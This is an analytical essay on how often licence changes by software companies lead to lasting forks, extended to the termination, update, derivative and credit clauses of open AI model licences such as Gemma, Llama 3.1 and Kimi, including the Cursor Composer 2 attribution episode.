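| Method of counting | Licence changes | Lasting forks | Share |
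|---|---|---|---|
| Foster, by project | About 18 | 5 | 28% |
| Foster, by decision, if each company has one entry | About 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Foster, by decision, if Elastic and HashiCorp have two entries each | About 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Dmitrenko, by project | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Dmitrenko, by licence change | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| Dmitrenko, by licence change, with Pekko added | 16 | 4 | 25% |

A lasting fork followed roughly one in five licence changes, or perhaps one in four. Extending Foster's count to 2026 makes little difference. The database company ScyllaDB dropped the AGPL for a source-available licence in December 2024, just after her paper appeared, and Dmitrenko records no fork of it. Including ScyllaDB would make her project rate 5 out of 19, or 26%.

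These percentages are rough. Even if the 16 changes were a random sample, three forks would be consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 43%. The sample is also biased, because both lists favour well-known products, which have more people able and willing to fork them. The rate is probably lower among obscure projects.

The figures also apply only to projects whose copyright one company controlled. In every licence change Dmitrenko catalogued, contributors had signed agreements that let that company relicense their work. None of the 43 projects governed by a foundation moved to a source-available licence. Synadia tried in April 2025, when it sought to withdraw the messaging system NATS from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and put it under the BSL. The Linux Foundation, the parent body, held the trademark, so Synadia could not have kept the name. The two sides reached an agreement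 on 1 May, and NATS stayed under Apache 2.0.

### Who wrote the code before and after

Foster studied three pairs of projects to see how each licence change affected the people doing the work. She collected the commits (recorded sets of changes) in each main code repository and matched their authors to employers, using GitHub profiles, email addresses and LinkedIn, or by asking people in the projects. Because this was slow, she checked by hand only the regular contributors, those with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, or five for the other projects. She compared the year before each licence change with the year after, or with the six months after for Redis.

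| Original project | Period | Regular contributors employed by the vendor | Regular contributors from outside | Share of added lines, vendor and outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Year before | 67 | 3 | 96% and under 1% |
| Elasticsearch | Year after | 65 | 2 | 96% and under 1% |
| Terraform | Year before | 21 | 2 | 93% and under 1% |
| Terraform | Year after | 24 | 2 | 90% and under 1% |
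| Redis | Year before | 6 | 12 | 80% and 12% |
| Redis | Six months after | 7 | 0 | 75% and 0% |

Elastic and HashiCorp had hardly any outside developers before they changed their licences. At Redis, outsiders had made 54% of the commits and employees 28%, although employees had added most of the lines through a few very large changes. After the licence change, none of the 12 regular outside contributors committed often enough to still count as regular. Some made one to three more commits, probably to finish work they had already started.

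Amazon sold Elasticsearch as a hosted service and created OpenSearch to keep offering the service. OpenSearch started from Elasticsearch 7.10.2, the last version under Apache 2.0. Nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in the previous year later worked on OpenSearch. Five of them were Amazon employees, including one who had joined from Elastic in November 2020. In the fork's first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80% of the added lines, while the two regular outside contributors wrote 7%.

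Amazon owned OpenSearch until September 2024, when the Linux Foundation took it over, although Dmitrenko describes it as a foundation-backed fork that appeared within months of the licence change. In the last year of Amazon's ownership, the regular contributors included 40 Amazon employees, who wrote 63% of the added lines, and six outsiders, who wrote 11%. One person at the database company Aiven wrote about three-quarters of the outsiders' lines.

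OpenTofu began with a manifesto asking HashiCorp to restore an open-source licence. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had supported it by 25 August 2023, when the organisers announced the fork, 15 days after the licence change. In its first year OpenTofu had only 31 regular contributors, from 11 organisations, and Foster found that none had previously contributed to Terraform. Ten Spacelift employees wrote 55% of the added lines, and employees of Env0 and Scalr wrote another 24%. All three companies sell services that manage Terraform for their customers, so HashiCorp's ban on competing uses threatened their main business.

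Valkey is the closest of the three to X.Org, because established contributors left Redis and took their knowledge of the code with them. The Linux Foundation announced Valkey eight days after Redis changed its licence. In its first six months, Valkey had 29 regular contributors at 10 companies, and 18 of those contributors had previously worked on Redis. The table lists only 12 outsiders because it leaves out people whose contributions to Redis were too small to count as regular.

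According to Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, the number of Valkey contributors had risen to 52 by the end of the fork's first year. They came from 13 companies and included 22 former Redis contributors. Most of the regular contributors were newcomers by then, which suggests that the fork could recruit people and did not depend only on the original group's anger.

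*Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025), a later count, reports smaller losses for Redis than Foster's: 9 of 24 contributors stopped working on it after the fork. Foster counted only regular contributors from outside the company, and Visser's group is presumably broader. Visser wrote for Percona, which sells support for Valkey, but bias towards the fork does not explain why his figure is lower than Foster's.

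Foster's study shows that forks can attract developers after a licence change. Its commit counts leave out planning, documentation and other work, and they don't measure how many people use a program, so the study can't establish how many users left the original.

### Changes without a lasting fork

MongoDB's 2018 licence change was the first of the wave and one of the strictest, but it led to no lasting fork. *Power Dynamics Rug Pulls Other Impact on Sustainability* (2025), an earlier version of Foster's talk, gives MongoDB and the error-tracking company Sentry as examples of relicensing without a popular fork.

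Cloud providers had the strongest reason to fork MongoDB's old code, and the money to do it. But the old licence was the AGPL, which many companies already avoided, so they had less to gain from a fork. By contrast, OpenSearch and Valkey started from permissive licences, and OpenTofu started from the Mozilla Public License, which requires people to share changes only to the files it covers. In January 2019 Amazon also launched DocumentDB, its own database, which accepts many of MongoDB's commands without using its code. Customers could move to it without rewriting their applications from scratch, so Amazon had little reason to maintain a public fork. Nobody has tested these explanations, but they fit the later cases fairly well.

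A permissive original licence did not guarantee a fork either. ArangoDB moved its database from Apache 2.0 to the BSL in early 2024, and Dmitrenko's catalogue records no fork of it. CockroachDB, another database, went from Apache 2.0 to the BSL in 2019 and to fully proprietary terms in November 2024, with no lasting fork after either change. By the second change, the recent code was no longer under an open-source licence, so a fork would have had to start from a version several years old. A vendor that tightens its terms in two steps can thus reduce the risk of a fork after the second.

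Sentry's Functional Source License, introduced in November 2023, bans competing products but lets companies use Sentry to track errors in their own software, and each version becomes permissively licensed after two years. Only a firm that wanted to sell a rival to Sentry would therefore have had a strong reason to pay developers to maintain a fork.

Confluent's licence change in December 2018 covered only tools built around Apache Kafka, a system for moving streams of data between programs. The Apache Software Foundation controls Kafka itself, so Kafka's licence stayed the same. Users could replace or do without a tool more easily than they could have replaced Kafka.

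Forks are hard to sustain even when people want them. *The Post-Valkey World* (2024), by the software analyst firm RedMonk, argues that most fail because they do not attract enough participants quickly. Its example is OpenSearch, which none of Amazon's large cloud competitors had committed to three years after the fork. A corporate buyer might therefore see a choice between a company that concentrated on search and Amazon, for which search was one product among hundreds. Valkey had Amazon, Google and Oracle behind it from the start. RedMonk also thought Redis was easier to fork than many projects because so many of its contributors worked outside the Redis company.

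None of the lists records whether users who had no fork to move to stayed on the last version under the old licence, switched to other software, accepted the new terms or ignored them. Some informal evidence suggests indifference. Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), who created Redis, describes a forum discussion in which someone asked whether people had moved to a fork. The replies included "never" and "who cares if I can use it". Sanfilippo has a stake in Redis, and forum respondents may not be typical, but a restriction on cloud providers gives most individual users little reason to act.

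### How often licensing is the motive

Older surveys started with forks and looked for their causes. In *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) identified 220 significant forks by searching English Wikipedia and inspecting about 1,500 pages. Legal issues were the main reason for 24 of them, or 10.9%. This category includes trademarks and compliance with encryption laws as well as licence disputes, so the share caused by licence changes is smaller. Technical disagreements caused 27.3% of the forks, and another 20% continued a project that its developers had abandoned or seemed likely to abandon.

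Foster also cites a 2022 study by Businge and colleagues, *Variant Forks – Motivations and Impediments*, to support the point that very few forks result from legal issues or relicensing.

These results are consistent with a rate of one in five, because the surveys estimate what share of forks began with a legal dispute, while Foster's and Dmitrenko's lists show what share of licence changes led to a fork. Developers disagree about technical matters far more often than companies relicense their products, so licensing can be a rare cause of forks even if a large minority of licence changes produce one.

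Assigning each fork one main reason also hides mixed cases. Robles and González-Barahona use X.Org as their example of a legal fork, but because of the quarrels of 2003, it could equally fit their category for forks started to make development more community-driven.

A fork can happen without a licence change when people lose influence over a project or access to its releases. Perforce kept the licence of Puppet, a tool for configuring servers, but made development and releases private, and Foster reports that this led to the OpenVox fork. Trino, a fork of Presto, came from a dispute over who controlled the project.

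XFree86's outcome was unusual among the forks that Robles and González-Barahona studied. Both the original and the fork were still active in 43.6% of their cases. The original ended in 29.8%, but most of those forks had started because it was already in decline. Only about one case in ten was like XFree86, where the original ended after a fork that began for some other reason.

### Reversals and the position of the forks

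Two of the three vendors in Foster's study later resumed offering an open-source licence. Elastic added the AGPL in August 2024, three and a half years after dropping Apache 2.0. Redis added it on 1 May 2025, a little over 13 months after dropping the permissive BSD licence. Neither company restored its old terms. HashiCorp, the third vendor, kept the BSL, and IBM bought it in February 2025.

The Open Group retreated from its licence change in 1998 early enough to prevent a split, but Elastic and Redis returned to open source only after rival projects were running. A company that had moved to Valkey could keep using it under the BSD licence, while Redis now offered the AGPL, which imposes obligations that the old licence did not. The reversal removed an objection to Redis but gave such a company no reason to return.

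The forks probably contributed to these decisions, but it is hard to say how much. At Redis, Sanfilippo had also rejoined the company and wanted an open-source licence. He did not claim credit for the change, but LWN (2025) quotes him as hoping that he had "contributed a little bit" to it. A vendor can also reverse a licence change without facing a fork. InfluxData announced in January 2025 that version 3 of its InfluxDB database would be available under the permissive MIT and Apache licences, and Dmitrenko lists no fork of it.

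Valkey's development is healthy. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey had slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of 2025. It also had more active contributors, though usually by fewer than ten, and they came from a wider range of organisations. RedMonk had expected activity to decline, as it usually does soon after a fork begins, but saw no sign of this. Visser found a wider gap in 2025, with Valkey averaging 80 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month and Redis 42. Commits and pull requests are not interchangeable measures, since a project can divide the same work into few or many requests.

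Unlike XFree86, Redis did not collapse. Sanfilippo again became one of its main contributors, and RedMonk's data show some outside developers, apparently from large users of the software. Foster's count of zero covers only the six months after the licence change, so it does not describe Redis in 2026.

There is much less evidence about users. Foster uses GitHub stars and personal copies as a rough indicator and concludes that the relicensed projects lost some users to the forks, more to OpenTofu and Valkey than to OpenSearch. This is weak evidence, because someone can star a project with one click without ever running the program. RedMonk thought in 2024 that OpenSearch had substantial usage but had done little to slow Elasticsearch.

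None of the three forks has eliminated the original. The usual result has been two maintained products that split the users between them, which is also the most common outcome in the 2012 survey. Most vendors that tighten a licence will not be displaced as XFree86 was, even when a fork succeeds.

### Whether relicensing paid

The vendors had a reasonable case for changing their terms. They paid most or all of the developers, while cloud providers could sell the same software as a service and contribute little in return. Elastic complained that Amazon was profiting without collaborating as Elastic had expected, and Redis said that cloud providers' sales made it hard to sustain its business. HashiCorp wanted to stop competitors from building on work they had not helped to fund. Foster's figures support part of this argument for Elastic and HashiCorp, whose employees wrote at least 90% of the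 added lines. The support is weaker for Redis, because employees of Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent and other companies made many of its commits.

RedMonk's *software licensing changes and their impact on financial outcomes* (2024) looked for a financial benefit in the accounts of four listed companies: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent. Revenue rose after each licence change, but where earlier figures existed, it had been rising at about the same rate before. Confluent had no earlier public figures for comparison because it went public in 2021, more than two years after its change. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell.

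RedMonk found no clear link between relicensing and a company's value. This is some evidence that a restrictive licence doesn't speed up growth, but it doesn't refute the vendors' argument. They were trying to stop cloud providers from taking their revenue, and if sales would otherwise have slowed, steady growth might mean they succeeded. Four companies are too few to settle the question, and their share prices also followed the wider market. RedMonk disclosed that three of the four were its clients.

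The comparison also gives little evidence of how a fork affects the vendor financially. MongoDB did best and had no lasting fork, while HashiCorp did worst and had two, but HashiCorp's figures covered only about a year after the change, and its valuation may have fallen for other reasons. Investors apparently thought relicensing was worthwhile before Valkey appeared. RedMonk reported that investors had begun asking founders when, rather than whether, they would relicense, and suggested that the risk of a fork might now make investors more cautious.

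### The conditions of 2004 in the later cases

Companies with money and a direct interest in the code backed all three forks Foster studied, as Red Hat and other vendors had backed X.Org. Amazon needed a search engine it could sell, Spacelift and its partners needed Terraform, and several cloud providers needed Redis. Such an interest may not be enough to produce a fork. When MongoDB changed its licence, Amazon could protect its business by imitating the product. The companies most likely to fund a fork are those that would lose sales under the new terms and can't easily replace the code.

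A fork benefits from experienced developers who leave the original project, as X.Org did when developers moved from XFree86, but it does not need them. Valkey had such developers, OpenSearch had a handful, and OpenTofu had none. OpenTofu's developers could learn how Terraform worked by reading its complete source, and their employers could pay them while they did so.

The later forks also did not need a successor organisation that was ready before the licence changed, as the X.Org Foundation had been. The Linux Foundation could provide neutral ownership, legal help and publicity within days or weeks. OpenSearch managed without a foundation for more than three years, although Amazon had trouble attracting regular outside contributors during that time.

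Conflict with the GPL played no visible part in these forks. The new licences restricted what companies could sell, so the affected firms had a more direct reason to refuse them than Linux distributors had to refuse XFree86's credit clause. The focus on sales also limited how many firms had a reason to refuse.

How much an earlier quarrel matters is less clear. Elastic and Amazon had been at odds since at least 2019, when Amazon published its own distribution of Elasticsearch. In 2018 Redis put restrictive terms on some of its add-on modules but promised to keep the core database under the BSD licence, a promise it broke in 2024. At HashiCorp the licence seems to have been the main grievance, since the group that later created OpenTofu first asked the company to restore open-source terms and promised to fork only if it refused. OpenTofu is therefore better evidence than X.Org that a licence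 change can cause a fork by itself, at least when the change threatens the business of several companies.

Linux distributors had near-total control over which X server people used, but that kind of control has not recurred. Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis could reach users directly through downloads and hosted services, so a cloud provider's decision to back a fork moved only some users to it. Where someone else does choose the software, users may hardly notice the change. Antirez says that people who ask a Linux system to install Redis and get Valkey don't care, as long as the few basic commands they use still work.

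## What model licences say about copies already released

X.Org, OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey each started from the last release under the old terms. Their developers could do this safely because those licences did not let a steward withdraw permission from people who complied. Some model licences work the same way, but others contain clauses that a steward could use against somebody who stays on an old release or develops it further.

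Five sets of terms cover most of the range. MIT and Apache 2.0 count as one set here because they treat old copies in much the same way. The other four are CreativeML Open RAIL-M (2022), which came with the first Stable Diffusion; Google's terms for Gemma models before Gemma 4; Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License (2024); and the 2026 licence for Kimi K3, a large language model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

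### Termination

The MIT licence has no termination clause. Apache 2.0 has a narrow one, under which a user who sues over patents in the software loses the patent rights but keeps the copyright permission. Open RAIL-M's patent clause and its "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright grant come from Apache 2.0. Under all three licences, users can keep running an old model as long as they meet the conditions.

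Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* let Google terminate the agreement if a user breaches any term. The user must then delete every copy of Gemma and of any derivative model, so a developer who had forked Gemma would lose the weights it had trained as well as the original ones. The Llama 3.1 licence also allows termination for breach and requires the user to delete Meta's materials. It ends automatically if the user sues, claiming that Llama infringes the user's own rights. The M2.5 licence from the Chinese developer MiniMax (2026) has almost the same two clauses. None of these companies can end a licence just because it has released a newer model.

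The Kimi K3 licence from Moonshot AI follows the MIT text and has no termination clause, but a company that sells access to K3 must sign a separate agreement once its revenue passes a threshold in any 12-month period, even if it has run the same copy all along. Llama's threshold of 700 million users applies to the number of users a firm had when Meta released the version, so a firm that grows past it afterwards needs no new permission for that version.

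### Changes to the terms and duties to update

The Gemma terms incorporate a separate list of forbidden uses, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which Google "reserves the right to update". The wording supports two readings. If the terms refer to whatever version of the policy is current, Google could ban a use next year for a model that somebody downloaded last year. But a user could reply that the agreement contains all the terms the parties agreed and gives Google no general power to amend it.

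Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes someone is breaking the terms. It cannot remotely disable a copy on another company's computer, so this right matters mainly for models that run on services Google controls.

The original Gemma terms contained the clause that conflicted most with staying on one version of a model. Willison (2024), in *Gemma*, noticed on the day of release that users had to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". He disliked this because people often run their own models so that an update can't break prompts they have tested. He then found a nearly identical duty in the Open RAIL-M licences for Stable Diffusion and for the models of BigScience, a research collaboration. Google dropped the duty within six weeks. The version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* dated 1 April 2024 keeps only the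 statement that Google may update Gemma.

The Open RAIL-M duty is probably weaker than it looks. It covers the latest version of "the Model", meaning the model the licence accompanies. A corrected copy of Stable Diffusion 1 would clearly qualify, but Stable Diffusion 2 came from a new training run and had its own licence, so it is arguably a different model. A user with a good reason to keep the old version could also argue that upgrading would take more than reasonable effort.

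### Duties that follow a derivative model

Publishing a fork means distributing a derivative model, so the old licence also determines what terms the publisher can offer. MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the notices. Under Open RAIL-M and the Gemma terms, the publisher must include the use restrictions in its own licence as an enforceable provision and give each recipient a copy of the original terms. The publisher may add conditions but not remove the use restrictions.

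The Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who redistributes the model to include a copy of the agreement, and it requires compliance with Meta's use policy. The Kimi K3 licence requires its notice in every substantial copy, and its conditions for large businesses also apply to derivative works.

A protest fork can therefore escape a steward's new restrictions but not those that already applied to the copy it started from. The same is true of Gemma, though no protest was involved. Google has put Gemma 4 under a separate licence, but the old terms, last revised in April 2026, still govern earlier models. Anyone who continues developing an older Gemma model must still pass on its restrictions, whatever Gemma 4's licence allows.

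### Training on a model's outputs

The developers of a fork might try to catch up by collecting the steward's newer model's answers to many questions and training the old weights on them. The licence of the new model would then matter as well as that of the old one.

MIT, Apache 2.0 and the Kimi K3 licence do not restrict training competing models on a model's outputs. However, a customer who uses a model through a host may have less freedom than someone who downloads it. Databricks, which sells data and AI services, forbids its customers to train competing models on the outputs of the Kimi models it offers.

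The Llama 2 licence banned using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. As Henderson and Lemley point out, Meta lifted the ban in the Llama 3.1 licence and instead required developers who use outputs this way to begin the new model's name with "Llama".

Under the Gemma terms, Google claims no rights in the model's outputs, and the outputs are not derivatives. But if a developer trains another model on them so that it performs similarly to Gemma, that model is a derivative and must carry Gemma's restrictions, even though it contains none of Google's weights. Open RAIL-M has a similar definition of a derivative.

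| Clause | MIT and Apache 2.0 | Open RAIL-M | Gemma before Gemma 4 | Llama 3.1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | Apache: patent rights only, after a patent suit | As Apache | For breach; delete the model and derivatives | For breach or certain lawsuits; delete Meta's materials | No clause |
| Steward's power over old copies | None | May restrict misuse remotely and update the model | May revise the use policy and restrict misuse remotely | Use policy applies; no stated power to revise it | None |
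| Duty to use the latest version | None | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts, until April 2024 at the latest | None | None |
| Duties on derivatives | Keep notices | Pass on use restrictions | Pass on use restrictions | Pass on the agreement; credit and naming rules | Keep notice; conditions for large businesses |
| Training on outputs | No limit | An imitating model is a derivative | An imitating model is a derivative | Allowed, with naming rule | No limit |

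### Which clauses would have stopped the 2004 freeze

If XFree86's old licence had required distributors to use the latest version, Red Hat and Mandrake could have kept shipping 4.3 after 4.4.0 came out only by arguing that the upgrade was unreasonable. They would have had a fair case, since the new terms were incompatible with the GPL. OpenBSD's case would have been weaker, because it objected on principle. Moving to X.Org would not have satisfied the requirement, because X.Org's server was not the XFree86 Project's latest version.

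A power to revise the conditions on copies already released would have been even more damaging. Dawes could have added the credit sentence to the terms for 4.3 and for RC2, the release candidate that X.Org built on. Every old copy would then have been subject to it, so freezing on an old version would have achieved nothing.

Termination for breach would not have affected a distributor that kept XFree86's notices in place. It might have hurt the kernel developers whom Dawes suspected of removing the notices, because a clause like Gemma's would have let him tell them to delete the code.

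If XFree86's licence had required people to pass on use restrictions, they could still have stayed on an old version or forked it, but all of XFree86, including Xlib, would have been incompatible with the GPL. Distributors would therefore have had to deal with the problem of linking GPL programs to Xlib years before 2004. Limits on the use of a model's outputs have no real counterpart in XFree86, since an X server produces pictures on a screen rather than material for building another X server.

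Users of a model under MIT, Apache 2.0, Llama 3.1 or the Kimi K3 licence can stay on the version they have or fork it, as long as they follow the licence terms. Users of an older Gemma or an Open RAIL-M model probably can too, but the steward could cite a clause against them.

### When the licence file changes around the release

All of this assumes that people know which licence came with their copy. With XFree86 they did, because Dawes announced the change in advance.

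The licence for MiniMax's M2.7, released in 2026, lets people use the model freely for non-commercial purposes but requires prior written authorisation for any commercial use (MiniMax, 2026). In the Nvidia forum thread *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, a developer complained that the repository's history contained "a proper license" which MiniMax had replaced "seemingly mere moments before release". Another user put the gap at six hours.

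Hugging Face repositories keep a history of their files, so a visitor can often find a licence that the developer has since replaced. Whether the visitor may rely on it depends on what the developer offered to the public. If outsiders could not get MiniMax's M2.7 weights while the earlier licence file was in place, that file was only a draft and gave nobody permission. The licence that accompanies M2.7 after its release also plainly forbids unauthorised commercial use. The best argument for relying on the earlier licence is that MiniMax published the whole history, including a snapshot that contains both the model and that licence. This argument seems weak, because the replacement shows that MiniMax had changed its mind before it offered the model.

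People who downloaded MiniMax's earlier M2 model have a better case. In *YES!!*, one of them, CyborgPaloma, congratulated the company on choosing MIT and later objected that it had switched to a modified version "after the fact". MiniMax's *Update LICENSE* shows that the label on the model's page changed from "mit" to "modified-mit" and that a link to a licence file on GitHub was added. Anyone who downloaded the model while the page offered plain MIT can argue that those terms still cover their copy, since MIT has no clause for withdrawing permission.

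MiniMax could argue that the label was a mistake and that the linked file had always contained the real terms. The recorded change affected only the label, so whether that argument holds depends on what the file contained on the day of the download. A company that plans to rely on an old licence should therefore save the licence, the model's page and the exact version's identifier along with the weights.

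### Credit clauses in model licences

Like Dawes, several model developers want companies that build on their work to acknowledge it. Moonshot added a credit clause to the MIT licence for Kimi K2 in July 2025 and kept it for later models. The clause requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name on its user interface (quoted in Willison, 2026).

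MiniMax's licence for M2.7 requires anyone who uses the model commercially, whatever the size of their business, to get MiniMax's authorisation and to display the words "Built with MiniMax M2.7" on a website, in a blog post or in the product documentation. Llama 3.1's licence requires "Built with Llama" in similar places, in addition to its rule about the names of derived models.

MiniMax's credit line is the closest to XFree86's, which a distributor could put in the documentation among other acknowledgements. Kimi's clause affects far fewer companies but is a greater burden on each, because customers will see the name whenever they open the product. Llama's naming rule affects even a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model. It also makes a fork's independence harder to advertise, because a fork of Llama 3.1 has to keep Meta's brand at the start of its name, whereas X.Org's developers could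 rename their server.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Kimi's credit clause had its most public test in March 2026, when Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor did not mention in its announcement that the model was based on Kimi K2.5.

A developer called Fynn found out within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a proxy on a local computer and read the name of the model it was requesting, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 too. A user quoted the credit clause in *Share your experience with Composer 2!* on Cursor's forum and asked why the company had not named Kimi. Yulun Du of Moonshot posted that Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into word fragments, was identical to Kimi's. *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built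 on Kimi K2.5* reports that he later deleted the post.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed that users were right about the base model. He said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said not mentioning Kimi in the announcement had been a mistake.

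Moonshot settled the matter on 20 March in a public statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Moonshot congratulated Cursor, said it was proud to see Kimi K2.5 "provide the foundation", and added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then openly named Kimi K2.5. It says Cursor compared possible base models on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how well they kept track of a program's state, and also considered how efficiently they would run.

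These statements do not establish whether Cursor ever broke the licence. Cursor was large enough for the credit clause to apply, having announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion in November 2025, about four times the threshold. The clause also covers derivative works, so Cursor's extra training did not exempt it. But a copyright owner can give one customer different terms, and the partnership agreement may have replaced or waived the credit clause. Moonshot did not publish the agreement. VentureBeat described the use as commercially licensed, but thought Cursor might not at first have met the attribution requirement.

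Moonshot's next licence, for Kimi K3, removes this doubt for future cases. Unlike the K2.5 clause, its credit clause exempts anyone who uses the model through Moonshot's own products or a certified hosting partner.

Cursor had commercial reasons to avoid even a short credit. VentureBeat pointed out that investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion as an AI research company, and that government and corporate customers might worry about a Chinese base model. A model on a company's servers is also harder for outsiders to identify than the XFree86 binaries that worried Dawes. Cursor acknowledged the base model because a developer noticed a name the company had forgotten to hide, and other users then demanded an explanation.

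Cursor's response to the licence terms looks most like acceptance through a separate agreement. It is weak evidence of how users react to tighter terms, because the credit clause had hardly changed since Kimi K2.

### Why these clauses seldom conflict with other licences

Most products built on models avoid the GPL conflict of 2004. The software that runs a model reads the weights from a separate file and can usually load a different model instead, so the two remain separate works even when a company ships them together. Many companies ship neither, because they run the model on their own servers and send customers only its answers. Popular programs for running models also tend to have MIT or Apache licences, which do not forbid extra conditions elsewhere in the product, such as a requirement to display "Kimi K3".

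Licences can still conflict when developers combine models. Chae and colleagues warn that copyleft licences suit models poorly, because it is unclear how far the licences' ban on extra restrictions would apply to fine-tuned models, outputs and models trained on those outputs.

Naming rules can also conflict. An earlier MiniMax licence required developers who used MiniMax's materials to train or improve a model to put "MiniMax" at the beginning of its name if they published it. If a developer fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on text generated by a model under that licence, both licences arguably apply to the result, and only one of the required names can come first. This contradiction is as strict as the one between the GPL and XFree86's clause, but it is much easier to avoid because the developer can generate the training text with another model.

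### Whether a developer could enforce the terms

A licence clause matters less if no court would enforce it. Henderson and Lemley question whether copyright covers model weights, partly because American copyright law requires a human author. Developers choose the data and the training method but not the billions of numbers that result. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

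Courts protect compiled programs even though no human writes them directly, but Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different. A compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. They are also sceptical of a claim based on the selection of training data, since developers mostly gather other people's work by automated means. The software that runs a model is probably protected, but users can replace it.

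Three recent rulings are relevant to whether a developer owns its model's weights, but none settles that question. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that copyright requires a human author, but the case concerned a picture that Thaler attributed entirely to a machine. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics, and the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs. The Munich and London cases concerned whether a model infringed someone else's copyright.

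If Henderson and Lemley are right, freezing on an old release is safer than the licence texts suggest, because someone who already has the weights doesn't need a copyright licence to keep using them. But ignoring a new licence is safer too, so a user who can take the new release without accepting its terms has less reason to help maintain a fork of the old one.

Developers' best reply is to rely on contract law instead. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official repository must click to accept its terms, and American courts usually enforce such agreements if the user had reasonable notice. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court held that copyright law did not override an ordinary contract between two parties. Henderson and Lemley think the protection contracts offer is shrinking, because some courts now refuse to enforce contracts that recreate rights copyright law withholds.

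Google tries to bind people who get Gemma from a third party. Anyone who publishes a Gemma derivative must bind their own recipients, and the terms cover Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from" and treat any use as acceptance. But people regularly re-upload models with the licence altered or missing, and a court may not hold users to terms they never saw. Chae and colleagues add that American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, which is how some developers publish their use policies.

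A clause's purpose also matters. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses, because courts may refuse to help a copyright owner suppress competition. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), for example, a court refused to enforce a software copyright because the licence barred customers from competing for 99 years. A credit clause does not stop anyone from competing, so it should be less open to that objection.

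A developer can sometimes get copies removed without suing. American copyright law encourages websites to remove material when an owner complains, and in March 2023 Meta sent takedown notices for unofficial copies of its first Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices. Takedown notices are therefore more useful against a single well-known fork than against a file that thousands of people already have.

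Established companies often comply without any threat. Ollama, which makes software for running models and also hosts them, offered M2.7 on its cloud service only after obtaining a commercial licence, according to BestHub. A hosting company is easy to identify and sue, and it will want the developer's cooperation when the next model comes out. It may well prefer signing an agreement to finding out in court whether the weights are copyrightable.

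## The cost of continuing from an old release, for code and for weights

Most licences let users stay on an old release or fork it, so the decision often comes down to cost. A simple rule, invented here for illustration, sets out the comparison. A company backs a fork only if its share of the fork's cost is lower than the cost of every alternative:

*sF* < min(*A*, *W*, *B*)

- *F* is the yearly cost of keeping the fork good enough that users lose nothing by choosing it over the steward's new release. The company pays a fraction *s* of it.
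- *A* is the cost of accepting the new terms: fees, the work of complying and the risk of further demands later.
- *W* is the cost of switching to a rival, including testing and any loss of quality.
- *B* is the cost of falling behind on the frozen version, such as lost customers, missing features and higher running costs.

Each quantity includes only spending the company would have avoided if the steward had published the new release on the old terms. The rule assumes the company won't knowingly break a licence, so ignoring the licence isn't one of the options.

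A company can also use a fork without backing it, and then its share is zero. The backers' shares still have to add up to *F*, so a fork needs some users for whom every alternative is expensive. Each backer's share depends on how many others join, which nobody knows at the start. Public pledges like those for OpenTofu let each company estimate its share before it commits.

### A Linux distributor in 2004

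Suppose a programmer in 2004 costs $150,000 a year with overheads, and a fork of XFree86 needs ten of them. One distributor lends two, at a cost of $300,000 a year. But large distributors already employed people to patch XFree86. If these two would each have spent ten months of the year patching it anyway, backing the fork costs the distributor only $50,000 extra.

Accepting licence 1.1 means printing one line of credit and paying somebody to check which files now conflict with the GPL, which would cost $75,000 if it took half a programmer's time. Switching would cost far more because XFree86 had no finished rival. The distributor would have to complete Packard's experimental server and write drivers for it, which might take thirty programmer-years and cost $4.5 million. Freezing avoids these costs, but the product would soon lack support for new graphics cards. If the distributor earns $10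 million a year from desktop customers and loses a tenth of that business, freezing costs it $1 million a year.

Forking is better than accepting by only $25,000, and one more month of extra work from each programmer would erase that difference. The outcome therefore depended on how each distributor valued *A*, which fits what happened. *A* was close to zero for NetBSD and effectively unlimited for Debian. Debian's volunteers also had no desktop sales to lose, which may help explain their long freeze.

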